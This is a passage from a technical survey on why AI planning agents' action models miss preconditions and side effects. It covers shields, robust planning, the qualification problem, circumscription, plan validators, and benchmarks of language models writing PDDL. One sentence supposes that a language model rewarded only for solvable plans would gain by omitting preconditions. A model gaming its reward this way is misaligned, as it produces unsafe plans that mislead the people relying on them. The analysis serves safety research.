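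Physical systems often give more warning of a model's errors than file systems do, because a file is usually either there or gone. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model predicts, the car will slow too little on an ordinary stop, and the monitor can report this before an emergency. Safety margins give the monitor more time to do so.

To prevent harm the first time an action would cause it, a system has to check the action before carrying it out. Hand-written guardrails do this, and so does the shield in Rodríguez and Sánchez's *SafeTap*. The shield corrects a walking robot's commands according to written rules and guarantees the result under stated assumptions about the environment. When nobody has written an adequate model of the environment, the check has to rely on a learned one.

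### SPICE

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) develops such a check for reinforcement-learning agents in training. Its system, SPICE, learns a model of how the environment changes in one step and uses it to compute a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the present state and planned actions that ensures safety afterwards. Weld and Etzioni's planner similarly worked backwards through an action to evade a threat. SPICE does this through several steps, using a linear approximation of its model and assuming the worst error within a stated bound.

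In one example, a car is travelling at 0.9 and the speed limit is 1. At each step its speed changes by a tenth of its acceleration, plus or minus an error of up to 0.01. If a₀ and a₁ are the next two accelerations, the car is sure to stay within the limit when

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the car cannot brake, a₀ can be at most 0.8, so when the learning agent proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield reduces it to 0.8 before the car speeds up. But if the real error were 0.05, perhaps because of a slope missing from the model, the car would reach 1.03 in a single step.

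Anderson and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in a safe state is still safe after i steps, within the period the shield looks ahead, with probability at least

(1 − δ)^i,

where δ limits the chance that the model's prediction is off by more than the error bound. If δ is 1 per cent, five steps are safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The proof also assumes that the linear approximation is sound.

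The table compares SPICE with CPO, which learns without a model of the environment, and CSC-MBPO, which uses a neural network to predict whether actions are safe. It gives the number of safety violations during training for six of the ten benchmarks and the total for all ten.

| Benchmark | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
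| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| All ten | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by 89 per cent compared with CPO and 73 per cent compared with CSC-MBPO, averaging the ratios from each benchmark. When the violations are added up across all benchmarks, the reduction compared with CSC-MBPO is 44 per cent, and all of it comes from the mountain car and the pendulum. In the other eight benchmarks, SPICE had slightly more violations than CSC-MBPO, 3,390 against 3,182. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may be too crude and that the shield may not look far enough ahead.

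The shield clearly helps in some settings, but an agent that needs thousands of violations to learn could not train on anyone's real files. SPICE also has no model at the start, so nothing restrains the agent while it collects its first data. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious model, which someone would have to supply, and refining it later.

### Planning around suspected errors

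An engineer may suspect that a precondition is missing without being sure. In *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) let the engineer mark possible preconditions and effects, each with a probability of being real. With K marks there are 2^K possible models. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

R(π) = Σ Pr(M), summed over every model M in which π succeeds.

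*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) derives the possible models from examples instead, and gives more weight to those that come up more often.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's engineer is 90 per cent sure that archiving needs space on the tape, and thinks there is an independent 20 per cent chance that it also needs a short file name. The tape is full and f has a long name, but the agent can also load a blank tape and shorten a file's name. A plan succeeds if it frees disk space without losing f. The percentages at the top of the table are the probabilities of the four models.

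| Plan | Neither needed (8%) | Only space needed (72%) | Only short name needed (2%) | Both needed (18%) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, delete | Succeeds | Loses f | Loses f | Loses f | 8% |
| Load tape, archive, delete | Succeeds | Succeeds | Loses f | Loses f | 80% |
| Shorten name, archive, delete | Succeeds | Loses f | Succeeds | Loses f | 10% |
| Load tape, shorten name, archive, delete | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 100% |

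If all four models were equally likely, the figures would be 25, 50, 50 and 100 per cent. Either way, the planner should choose the last plan, which takes two extra steps but works whichever suspicion is right.

The planner has to count the loss of the file as a failure. If success meant only freeing some disk space, every plan would score 100 per cent, because deletion works whether or not the archive command did. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between actions that stop the plan when a precondition is false and actions that do nothing while the plan continues. The silent archive command is of the second kind, so the plan goes on to delete the file even when archiving has failed.

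Choosing the most robust plan can also be unsafe. If the agent could not rename files, its best plan would be 80 per cent robust and would lose f one time in five, whereas doing nothing would lose no files. A safe agent should therefore refuse any plan that might break a dont-disturb constraint under even one suspected model. For missing preconditions, the simplest way to ensure this is to treat every suspected precondition as real, as Safe Action Model learning does with every precondition that its traces have not ruled out.

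Computing robustness exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many suspected errors, so practical planners approximate it. More fundamentally, the calculation covers only the errors somebody has listed. If the engineer had suspected the file name but not the tape, a plan to shorten the name, archive the file and then delete it would have scored 100 per cent, and the agent would still have lost the file.

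## Can the preconditions of an action be listed completely?

Planning around suspected errors protects an agent only from the errors its engineer has listed. Even a patient engineer who tries to list everything an action needs faces an obstacle, which McCarthy (1977) named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*.

John McCarthy illustrated the problem in a 1980 paper with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. An engineer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and any reader will still think of another, such as that the boat isn't chained to the bank. McCarthy had met the same difficulty in the 1960s, when he and Patrick Hayes tried to formalize a telephone call. Their rule was that if you look up somebody's number and dial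 it, you will be in conversation with them. They quickly thought of seven exceptions, including a page torn out of the directory and a number somebody had inked over, and saw no end to the list.

The standard example is now a car that will not start because of a potato in its tailpipe. Thielscher uses it in *The Qualification Problem* to show that even a complete list of preconditions would not be enough. A driver who treated an empty tailpipe as an ordinary precondition would have to check it before every journey, along with everything else on the list. Somebody could still block the pipe while the driver walked to the door.

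Thielscher also distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, which allow the action but prevent its usual result. For the disk-cleaning agent, the full tape is a weak qualification because the archive command runs but writes nothing.

### What stays the same, and what changes indirectly

Two related problems concern effects. The frame problem is how to express what an action does not change. In ordinary logic, a program cannot conclude that someone who wakes up and then eats breakfast is still awake without an axiom that eating breakfast keeps people awake. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the number of such frame axioms at up to about 2 × A × F for A actions and F predicates. The disk-cleaning agent, with two actions and five predicates, could need 20, including one for the fact that archiving a file leaves the drive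 online. PDDL does not need these axioms because it assumes that facts not mentioned in an action's effects stay the same.

The ramification problem is the problem of accounting for an action's indirect effects. If a shortcut on the desktop points to f, deleting f breaks the shortcut, although the delete command changes only the file. Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot infer this, so the engineer must list the broken shortcut among the effects of deletion.

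General laws can replace some of these lists. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning about action. II* (1988), qualify an action by general constraints on the domain instead of a list of specific facts, much as McIlraith derived preconditions for the power plant's pump. One such law might be that the tape never holds more than its capacity. But this law does not determine what happens when the agent archives a file on a full tape. One drive may reject the new file, which gives the action a precondition, and another may overwrite the oldest file, which gives it an indirect effect. Both drives satisfy the law, so somebody still has to find out which one the agent has.

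Thielscher objects that this approach narrows McCarthy's problem. A precondition derived from a constraint is still an ordinary precondition, which the planner must prove before relying on the action, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a sensible agent takes for granted.

### Does every model have a gap?

The qualification problem suggests a general argument against trusting any action model:

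1. A real action depends on an open-ended set of conditions. Whatever list someone writes, something not on it could make the action fail.
2. An action model is finite.
3. Therefore every action model is over-permissive somewhere.

Models are finite, but a single precondition can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "the drive is in working order" excludes every possible fault in the drive. However, the agent cannot observe this directly. It has to infer it from something like a status light, which can be wrong in endlessly many ways. The argument that preconditions cannot be listed completely is therefore sounder if it is about conditions that the agent can check.

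Making a model more restrictive does not protect against an obstacle that its vocabulary cannot describe, unless the model allows no actions at all. For example, requiring a tape to be empty does not rule out a worn tape. Safe Action Model learning avoids this problem only by assuming that the vocabulary can express every real precondition.

The claim that conditions are open-ended is the most doubtful part. The rules of chess specify completely when a player may castle. An airline can likewise make its list of permissions complete by deciding exactly which tickets its agent may cancel and enforcing those rules in software. Complete lists also seem possible for software interfaces in general. The archive command is a program of finite length, so a programmer could read it and list every condition under which it returns without copying the file.

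That list would be complete only as long as everything beneath the program worked. It would not cover a fault in the operating system, or a worn tape that accepts data but cannot return it. How much this matters depends on the action's intended effect. Marking a ticket as cancelled changes a record in a database, and engineers can come close to listing what that requires. A backup has to be readable next year, which depends on the condition of a tape in a cupboard. The reply from engineered settings is therefore right about rules and nearly right about much ordinary software, but it gets weaker as the intended effect depends more on things outside the computer.

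Engineers can also change the interface so that the agent needs a shorter list. Suppose the archive command read each file back from the tape and reported success only if the two copies matched. The command could still fail for endless reasons, but the agent would not need to know them. It would only have to stop when the command did not report success. This check turns most weak qualifications into visible failures, though it cannot detect later damage.

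Even where the argument shows that a model is over-permissive in some situation, that situation may never arise. A model of starting a car is over-permissive if it omits the precondition that no potato is blocking the tailpipe, but most drivers could use it all their lives without encountering the error. The argument shows that a proof from the model cannot be unconditional, but it does not show that the model is too dangerous to use.

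### Circumscription

McCarthy's own answer began from the fact that people manage without complete lists. They assume that the tailpipe is clear unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Circumscription is a way to express this assumption in logic. The engineer adds a predicate, usually written Ab, for anything abnormal. The rule for archiving becomes

Poss(archive(f), s) ↔ on-disk(f, s) ∧ drive-online(s) ∧ ¬Ab(tape, s),

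where s is a situation and Poss means that the action works there, with its usual effects. (Thielscher uses Poss more narrowly: it is true whenever the agent can perform the action, even if the usual effects do not follow.) The engineer does not have to say everything that could make a tape abnormal.

A program then keeps only the minimal scenarios that fit the axioms. A scenario is minimal if no other that fits the axioms has a strictly smaller set of abnormalities. The program may conclude whatever is true in all of these minimal scenarios. If the axioms include no facts about the tape, nothing is abnormal in the minimal scenarios, so the program concludes that archiving will work. If the engineer adds that a full tape is abnormal and that this tape is full, every scenario contains the abnormality, so the program withdraws its conclusion. Logics in which new information can remove a conclusion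 are called nonmonotonic.

If the rule lists only the file and the drive, and the agent sees archiving fail although both are in order, the observation contradicts the rule. Including Ab in the rule avoids this contradiction, because the agent can conclude that something is wrong with the tape. Thielscher also lets the engineer rank abnormalities by likelihood, so the agent can look for the most plausible explanation of a failure.

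### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would solve the frame problem too, with an axiom that facts persist through an event unless something about them is abnormal. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms say that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting with a loaded gun kills, and that death is an abnormal change to being alive. Nothing in them mentions any effect of waiting. But circumscription leaves two minimal scenarios:

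| | Expected scenario | Unwanted scenario |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, person alive | Gun loaded, person alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, person alive | Gun not loaded, person alive |
| After shooting | Person dead | Person alive |
| The only abnormality | Being alive ends with the shot | Being loaded ends with the wait |

Each scenario has one abnormality, and neither scenario's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both are minimal. A program can therefore conclude only that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to develop.

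As a remedy, they considered preferring scenarios in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, but they pointed out that it might not if several years passed before the shot, because it would then be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Their deeper complaint was that logicians were choosing the rule for minimizing abnormalities because it gave conclusions the logicians already knew to be right. The circumscription axioms then do little more than restate what somebody has worked out by other means.

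The same problem affects preconditions. Suppose the tape has room for either f or g but not both, and the agent tries to archive f and then g. The first copy fills the tape, so the second should fail. In an unwanted minimal scenario, the tape is abnormal at the start for no reason, so f is never copied and there is still room for g. Each scenario again has one abnormality, so the agent cannot conclude that archiving f will work. Thielscher illustrates this defect with a robot that glues a toy block to a table, and removes it by taking causes into account. Copying f causes the tape to be full when the agent archives g, but nothing causes the tape to be abnormal at the start, so the agent assumes that it isn't.

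The defect was safe for the owner of the files, because an agent that cannot conclude that f will reach the tape has no grounds for deleting f. Thielscher's remedy makes the agent useful again, but it also lets the agent delete f after an archive command that failed for a cause nobody had listed.

### Reiter's axioms

Raymond Reiter found a simpler treatment in 1991, and it does not require a search for minimal scenarios. As Soutchanski explains it, the engineer writes one precondition axiom for each action and one successor-state axiom for each predicate. If do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s, the general form for a predicate F is

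F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)),

where γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true and γ⁻ every way it can make F false. For the disk-cleaning agent, two of these axioms are

on-tape(f, do(a, s)) ↔ a = archive(f) ∨ on-tape(f, s)

on-disk(f, do(a, s)) ↔ on-disk(f, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f).

A file is on disk after an action if it was there before and the action did not delete it, so the agent needs no separate axiom for the fact that archiving f leaves it on disk. It needs seven axioms instead of the 20, not counting some routine ones for the fact that different names refer to different actions. This approach also gives the correct result for the shooting story. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it or it was loaded before, so it is still loaded after the wait.

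The precondition axioms show exactly where the qualification problem enters. An engineer can safely write

Poss(archive(f), s) → on-disk(f, s) ∧ drive-online(s),

because this only says that archiving requires these two conditions, and it stays true however many others there are. But a planner cannot use it to prove that archiving will work. For that it needs the arrow in the other direction, from the conditions to the action, and on a full tape the reversed statement is false. Soutchanski's course takes the step openly: it ignores "minor" qualifications and assumes that the engineer has specified all the preconditions.

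The successor-state axioms depend on a similar assumption, causal completeness, which means that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every way an action can make a fluent true or false. The engineer must also have written all indirect effects into them, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. If the drive makes room for f by overwriting an old file g, and the axiom for on-tape omits this effect, one can validly prove from the axiom that g is still on the tape even though it is gone. Reiter solved the problem of writing down what an engineer knows about actions in a short and usable form, but his axioms provide no way to detect effects the engineer does not know about.

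### Why the assumption of normality is riskier for a safe agent

Drivers who assume that their tailpipes are clear are almost always right, and when they are wrong they lose a little time and learn what happened. The same habit is much worse when one failure does lasting damage. Suppose archiving fails silently once in a thousand times, independently each time, and an agent archives and deletes ten files a day. After a year, the chance that it has destroyed at least one file is

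1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

The agent's assumption was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Circumscription ignores both how often an assumption fails and how much harm a failure does. It assumes an obstacle is absent until there is evidence of it, whether the chance of that obstacle is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Normal conditions also depend on where the agent works. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia. Designers from a country where people sleep in raised beds could easily fail to write "nobody is lying on the floor" as a precondition of vacuuming, because it was nearly always true in the homes they knew.

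An agent could rely on the assumption of normality only for reversible actions. Its planner could mark each predicted fact that depends on the assumption and block any irreversible action that relies on a marked fact. The disk-cleaning agent would then archive f without checking for every possible fault, but would have to read the tape before deleting the original. Like similar precautions, this rule depends on the engineer knowing which actions are irreversible.

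### Conditions that have no name

The engineer of the disk-cleaning agent had the predicate tape-has-space but left it out of one rule, which can cause the agent to lose a file. A careful reviewer, a repair program or a learner that starts with every literal could in principle add the missing term. A worn tape can also lose a file, but the agent has no predicate for wear. None of these remedies can add "the tape is not worn" until somebody gives the agent that predicate and a way to find out whether it is true.

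A predicate like Ab(tape), which stands for unknown trouble with the tape, lets the agent record a failure and stop relying on the tape. But the predicate does not help the agent predict the failure, because the agent cannot tell an abnormal tape from a normal one until something goes wrong. To predict failures, the agent needs a more specific predicate, from an engineer or a method that invents predicates from data.

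### Side effects that the planner cannot see

A model's vocabulary also limits which effects it can represent, and a missing effect is often harder to notice than a missing precondition. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. They list the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons models omit relevant details. In one of their examples, a self-driving car does not slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the car's model represents travel time but not wet clothes, driving fast through a puddle is its best choice. Side effects like this, which do not stop the agent from completing its task, are typically hard to identify at design time.

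The disk-cleaning agent could have such side effects for several reasons. If the drive overwrites old files, the vocabulary can describe the change with on-tape(g), but the model lacks the effect. If archiving made private files readable to everyone with access to the tape, no predicate would describe the change, so the user could not write a dont-disturb constraint against it. An agent may also predict a change correctly without any information that it is unwelcome. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable.

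Some methods handle this last case by restricting which features of the environment an agent may change, including features the user may or may not care about. These restrictions can protect things that nobody has called valuable, but only if the model represents them. They would therefore prevent the scratch but not the leak of private files.

Feedback from people can teach an agent to avoid even side effects that it cannot observe. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method from their earlier work in which the agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects and receives penalties in proportion to their severity. It learns to predict the penalties and then looks for behaviour that reduces them. To do this, it needs to observe only the conditions that trigger a side effect. A car that can detect puddles can learn to slow down for them, even if its model has no representation of a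 wet coat. Similarly, an agent whose users complained about vanished backups could learn not to archive on a full tape if it had the predicate tape-has-space. Without that predicate, the complaints would seem to follow archiving at random, and the agent could reduce them only by archiving less.

The method has two drawbacks for a safe agent. The agent can learn about a side effect only after somebody has suffered it and reported it. The agent also puts its task first, and avoids side effects only if doing so worsens its performance by no more than a fixed amount. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. Dont-disturb, by contrast, overrides the user's goal, but it applies only to harms that the user can express in the agent's vocabulary.

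Missing knowledge can also make an agent too cautious. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars' software did not include the fact that edging forward startles the birds into leaving. Engineers noticed because the cars were visibly stuck, and they added the missing effect. A car that splashes pedestrians still arrives on time, so its engineers may hear about the problem only if a pedestrian complains.

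## Does a valid plan show that the model is right?

A developer who cannot list every precondition can still test the model before relying on it. The easiest test is to check whether a planner can find plans for some sample problems. As with LLM-DMGR's drafts, solving any number of these problems is no evidence that the preconditions are complete.

### What a plan validator proves

A plan validator checks a plan against an action model one step at a time. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a validator can be simpler than a planner, and people can inspect it more thoroughly.

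Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the best-known validator, which checked several thousand plans for the third International Planning Competition. VAL also handles quantities that change continuously, such as the charge of a battery, for which checking the start and end of an action is not enough. In one example from the paper, t⁴ − 3t + 1 has to stay above zero between times 0 and 3. It is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1, so a plan with this requirement is invalid. When a plan fails, VAL suggests changes to the plan, taking the model as given.

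Validators can also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL treated the facts P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same, apparently because the names spell the same letters when run together. They used this to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. The competition's benchmark problems had not revealed the bug.

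They therefore wrote a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan is easier for a person to check than the corresponding part of VAL because it takes 50 lines instead of 224. The verified validator runs about as fast as VAL on most benchmarks. Users still have to trust the definition, Isabelle itself, and the unverified code that reads the input files and displays the result. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to plans whose actions take time.

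With a verified validator, a developer has very little reason to doubt that a plan follows from the model. But the validator's correctness theorem doesn't cover how real tape drives behave, so the validator would still certify the disk-cleaning agent's plan that destroys the file.

### Deleting a precondition keeps every plan valid

Let M be an action model, and let M⁻ be the same model with one precondition p deleted from one action. Every plan that is valid in M is also valid in M⁻:

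1. The plan starts from the same initial state in both models.
2. Suppose that after some number of steps it has reached the same state s in both. The next action is applicable in M, so s satisfies all the preconditions it has in M. In M⁻ the action has the same preconditions or the same ones without p, so s satisfies those too.
3. The action has the same effects in both models, so it leads to the same next state.
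4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 to the end of the plan gives the same final state, which contains the goal facts.

A problem that M can solve therefore stays solvable in M⁻. The same holds after a second deletion, and a third, until no action has any preconditions left. The proof also covers preconditions that contain "or" and "not", provided the deletion makes the condition easier to satisfy. (Deleting q from "p or q" makes it harder.)

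Since the plan passes through the same states in both models, it satisfies the same dont-disturb constraints in both. Requiring each test plan to be safe as well as valid therefore doesn't help a developer who checks safety with the same faulty model.

Some missing effects go undetected in the same way. In plain STRIPS, preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If the model omits that an action makes a fact false, each predicted state still contains every fact it would contain under the correct model, and perhaps more, so every step remains applicable. For example, a model that leaves out the overwriting of old files would pass every solvability test that the correct model passes.

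Adding a precondition can make a problem unsolvable, so this kind of test does detect over-restrictive models. In each of three test problems for the disk-cleaning agent, f starts on disk only, and the goal is to free space and have f on tape. The table shows whether a planner finds a plan for each problem.

| State of the tape | Correct model | Model without tape-has-space | Model that requires an empty tape |
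|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half full | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full | No | Yes | No |

A developer who tests the models on an empty tape and a half-full one, expecting a plan for each, will notice the error in the over-restrictive model but not in the over-permissive one. A full tape exposes the missing precondition only if the developer knows that this problem should have no solution, so test suites should include problems that ought to be unsolvable. These are harder to check because a planner has to rule out every possible plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich suggest a verified checker for proofs of unsolvability as a next step, but the developer would still have to think of testing a full tape.

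Researchers still use solvability to measure success. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to write PDDL from a planner's feedback, without examples written by people. On its planning benchmark, an attempt counts as solved if the generated PDDL is syntactically correct and the returned plan meets the goal conditions. If developers rewarded a language model only for solved attempts, and checked each plan against the action model it had generated, every precondition it wrote could only lower its chance of reward.

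### Solvable but wrong problem descriptions

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-scale study to measure the gap between solvable and correct files. It tested problem descriptions, which list the objects, the initial state and the goal. The study collected 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct PDDL file, and used an algorithm written to recognise when two different files describe the same problem. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent could be parsed and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct.

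An argument similar to the deletion proof applies to goals. If a problem file omits one of the goal facts, every plan that met the full goal still meets the reduced one. For example, a file for the disk-cleaning agent that lists free space as a goal but omits having f on tape is easier to solve than the correct file.

GPT-4o is old, and later models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* reports results on problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. The table shows the share of final files that were correct.

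| Language model | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Each run covered about 60 problems, so the figures are rough and not directly comparable with GPT-4o's. Still, the strongest models have almost closed the gap on these classical problems.

The gap between passing automatic checks and being correct may not have closed for problems with durations and quantities. Between 93 and 100 per cent of the files written by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the automatic checks, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference file. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, since this comparison is strict and a task can have more than one correct description. One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare each file with the English text. When the researchers judged 24 outputs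 by hand, the language model agreed with them on 13, little better than chance.

These tests don't show that language models write good action models, because the input always included the correct action model, with its preconditions.

### Testing in both directions

To find a missing precondition, a developer needs to test plans against something other than the candidate model. Two-way validation checks the candidate's plans in a model that the developer trusts, and the trusted model's plans in the candidate. Oswald and colleagues used it to compare drafted actions with the originals. In *SPAR*, which concerns planning models for drones, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call success in the first check feasibility and success in the second interpretability.

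By the deletion proof, a candidate whose only fault is a missing precondition accepts all the trusted model's plans, so those plans can never expose the fault. Testing the candidate's own plans in the trusted model can. For example, when the tape is full, the candidate produces the plan archive(f), delete(f), which fails at the first step in the trusted model. The reverse is true of an over-restrictive model. Its own plans all work in the trusted model, but it rejects some of the trusted model's plans, such as archiving f to a half-full tape.

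Oswald and colleagues combined the pass rates in the two directions into one score for their search over repairs. That is reasonable for ranking drafts, but a developer of a safe agent should keep the two rates separate, because a low feasibility rate means plans that go wrong in reality, while a low interpretability rate mostly means missed opportunities.

The choice of test problems can hide important errors. Oswald and colleagues use problems that the trusted model can solve. The problem with the full tape has no solution in the correct model, so it would not be in the test set, and the missing precondition might never come up. It could still come up by chance if f were already on the full tape. The problem would then be solvable by deleting f, but a planner asked for many alternative plans might also propose archive(f), delete(f), which needlessly archives f again and fails in the correct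 model.

Checking that a plan is valid can also miss an omitted side effect. Suppose the real drive overwrites an old file g when the tape is full, and the candidate model omits this effect. The candidate's plan to archive f and then delete it passes because it runs in the trusted model and reaches the goal, even though it destroys g. The trusted model's plan also passes in the candidate. To catch the error, the developer has to compare the two models' predicted states after each step, or check the dont-disturb constraints in the trusted model's states.

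A formal comparison can remove the dependence on samples. In *D-VAL*, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) present a tool that proves whether two action models are functionally equivalent, meaning that they can solve the same problems for any set of objects. They prove the method sound and complete, and it took less than 43 seconds on every domain they examined. But this equivalence is too weak for a safe agent. Suppose the agent can switch the tape drive on and off, and the candidate model's archive action lacks the precondition drive-online. If the candidate's plan archives a file with the drive off, the correct model has a plan that reaches the same result by switching the drive on, archiving the file and switching the drive off again. The two models therefore solve the same problems, but the candidate's plan fails when the agent carries it out.

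### Twenty-four new domains

*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 24 new domains, written by hand so that they would not be in the models' training data. Eight are easy, eight medium and eight hard. In one, firefighters clear debris from hallways and carry people to safety. The hard domains use features beyond STRIPS, such as effects that occur only under certain conditions or apply to every object of a type.

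They tested nine language models: o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, two sizes of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Mixtral. None is close to the frontier in late 2026. Each model received a summary of the domain and a full list of predicates with explanations, and had to write the actions. The action descriptions came in three versions. The shortest gave only a name and parameters, the next added one sentence, and the longest also mentioned every precondition that the action makes false.

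Most drafts parsed after up to three corrections. When the language models had one-sentence descriptions and could revise earlier actions as they went along, they averaged 94 per cent in the easy domains, 89 per cent in the medium ones and 71 per cent in the hard ones. Preconditions again tended to score lower than effects. With the longest descriptions, o4-mini scored 95 out of 100 for effects and 75 for preconditions when it wrote each action separately. These descriptions leave out preconditions that an action does not change. For archiving, drive-online and tape-has-space are both preconditions of this kind.

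Tantakoun and colleagues ran the two-way test on the 16 easy and medium domains, with two problems per domain and up to 100 plans per problem. The best result was 5 equivalent domains out of 16, from GPT-5-mini with the shortest descriptions. In most other cases, GPT-5-mini and the other language models wrote action models that produced plans, but at least one plan failed in one direction or the other. Because the test can miss errors, the true number of equivalent domains may be lower than 5. The test is also strict, since one failed plan in several hundred is enough to fail a domain.

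The planner that produced the 100 plans could not handle the hard domains, so the researchers used a simpler test there. For four problems in each of the eight domains, they found one plan with the draft and one with the true model, then checked each plan in the other model. Across nine language models, this gave 288 cases, all with the shortest descriptions.

| Result in the hard domains | Cases |
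|---|---|
| The draft gives no plan | 108 |
| The draft's plan fails in the true model | 119 |
| Only the true model's plan fails in the draft | 3 |
| Both plans work | 58 |

About two thirds of the 180 plans from drafts failed in the true model. In roughly half of these failures, the draft accepted the true model's plan, so the researchers classed the draft as over-permissive. In the other half, neither plan worked in the other model. The researchers report that over-permissive drafts were the most common discrepancy and attribute this to missing preconditions. However, they were the most common only among drafts that gave a plan, since even more drafts gave none. The class also includes more than missing preconditions, because a false effect can make a plan fail in the same way.

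Solvability can be misleading. GPT-5-mini's drafts gave a plan in 31 of the 32 cases, more than any other language model's, but both plans worked in only 8. GPT-OSS-120b's drafts gave a plan in fewer cases, 24, but both plans worked in 11.

### Finding a predicate that is not there

The second half of the benchmark tests whether language models can find errors in an action. The researchers took actions from the eight medium domains and altered many of them by adding a false predicate, deleting a correct one, or adding an effect that wrongly reverses a precondition. The language model received the domain description, the rest of the PDDL and the action, and had to detect whether there was an error, choose the error from a list, or name the predicate without a list. The table gives the average accuracy of all nine language models with zero and with two worked examples in the prompt.

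| Form of question | Added, no examples | Missing, no examples | Added, two examples | Missing, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.0% | 70.5% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| Choose from a list | 69.8% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Name the predicate | 54.9% | 44.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Tantakoun and colleagues write that missing predicates were the hardest in every form of question, but their averages show this only for the first and last forms. When the language models could choose from a list, they found missing predicates more often than added ones, probably because the list contains the missing predicate and they only have to recognise it. Without the list, they have to come up with a predicate that appears nowhere in the action. A developer checking a real action model has no such list, but could go through every predicate in the vocabulary and ask whether the action needs it. Two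 worked examples also removed most of the gap when the language model had to name the predicate.

The researchers also conclude that language models tend to report errors that are not there. Over all the yes-or-no questions asked without examples, they count 189 false positives and 50 false negatives among 1,080 answers. They never define "positive", but they write as if it means a reported error, which would make the 189 false alarms. This fits most of the questions, which ask whether the action contains a particular kind of error. But one type asks whether the action's predicates are correct, so "yes" means that there is no error. If a positive is any "yes", the 189 are a mixture of false alarms and overlooked errors. If it means that the action is correct, they are all overlooked errors, and the conclusion should be the opposite. The totals of 432 actual positives and 648 actual negatives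 do not show which definition was used. Developers therefore cannot safely assume from this result that a language model reviewing actions will raise false alarms more often than it overlooks errors. The comparison of missing and added predicates is unaffected, because it uses only the share of correct answers.

### Checking plans instead of preconditions

A missing precondition can be easier to notice in a plan than in a model. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had language models write both the action model and the problem file, then ran the resulting plans in simulated environments that the language models had not seen. In one domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, drafts of the action model often let the arm take a ring from underneath another because the description does not rule this out.

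Their system includes a reviewer, also a language model, that reads the description and the plan but not the PDDL. If a step pulls out a buried ring, the reviewer reports the problem so that the main language model can revise the draft. The table shows how many of 106 test problems ended in each way, and the last row shows the results without the reviewer.

| Language model | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan fails | Plan works |
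|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
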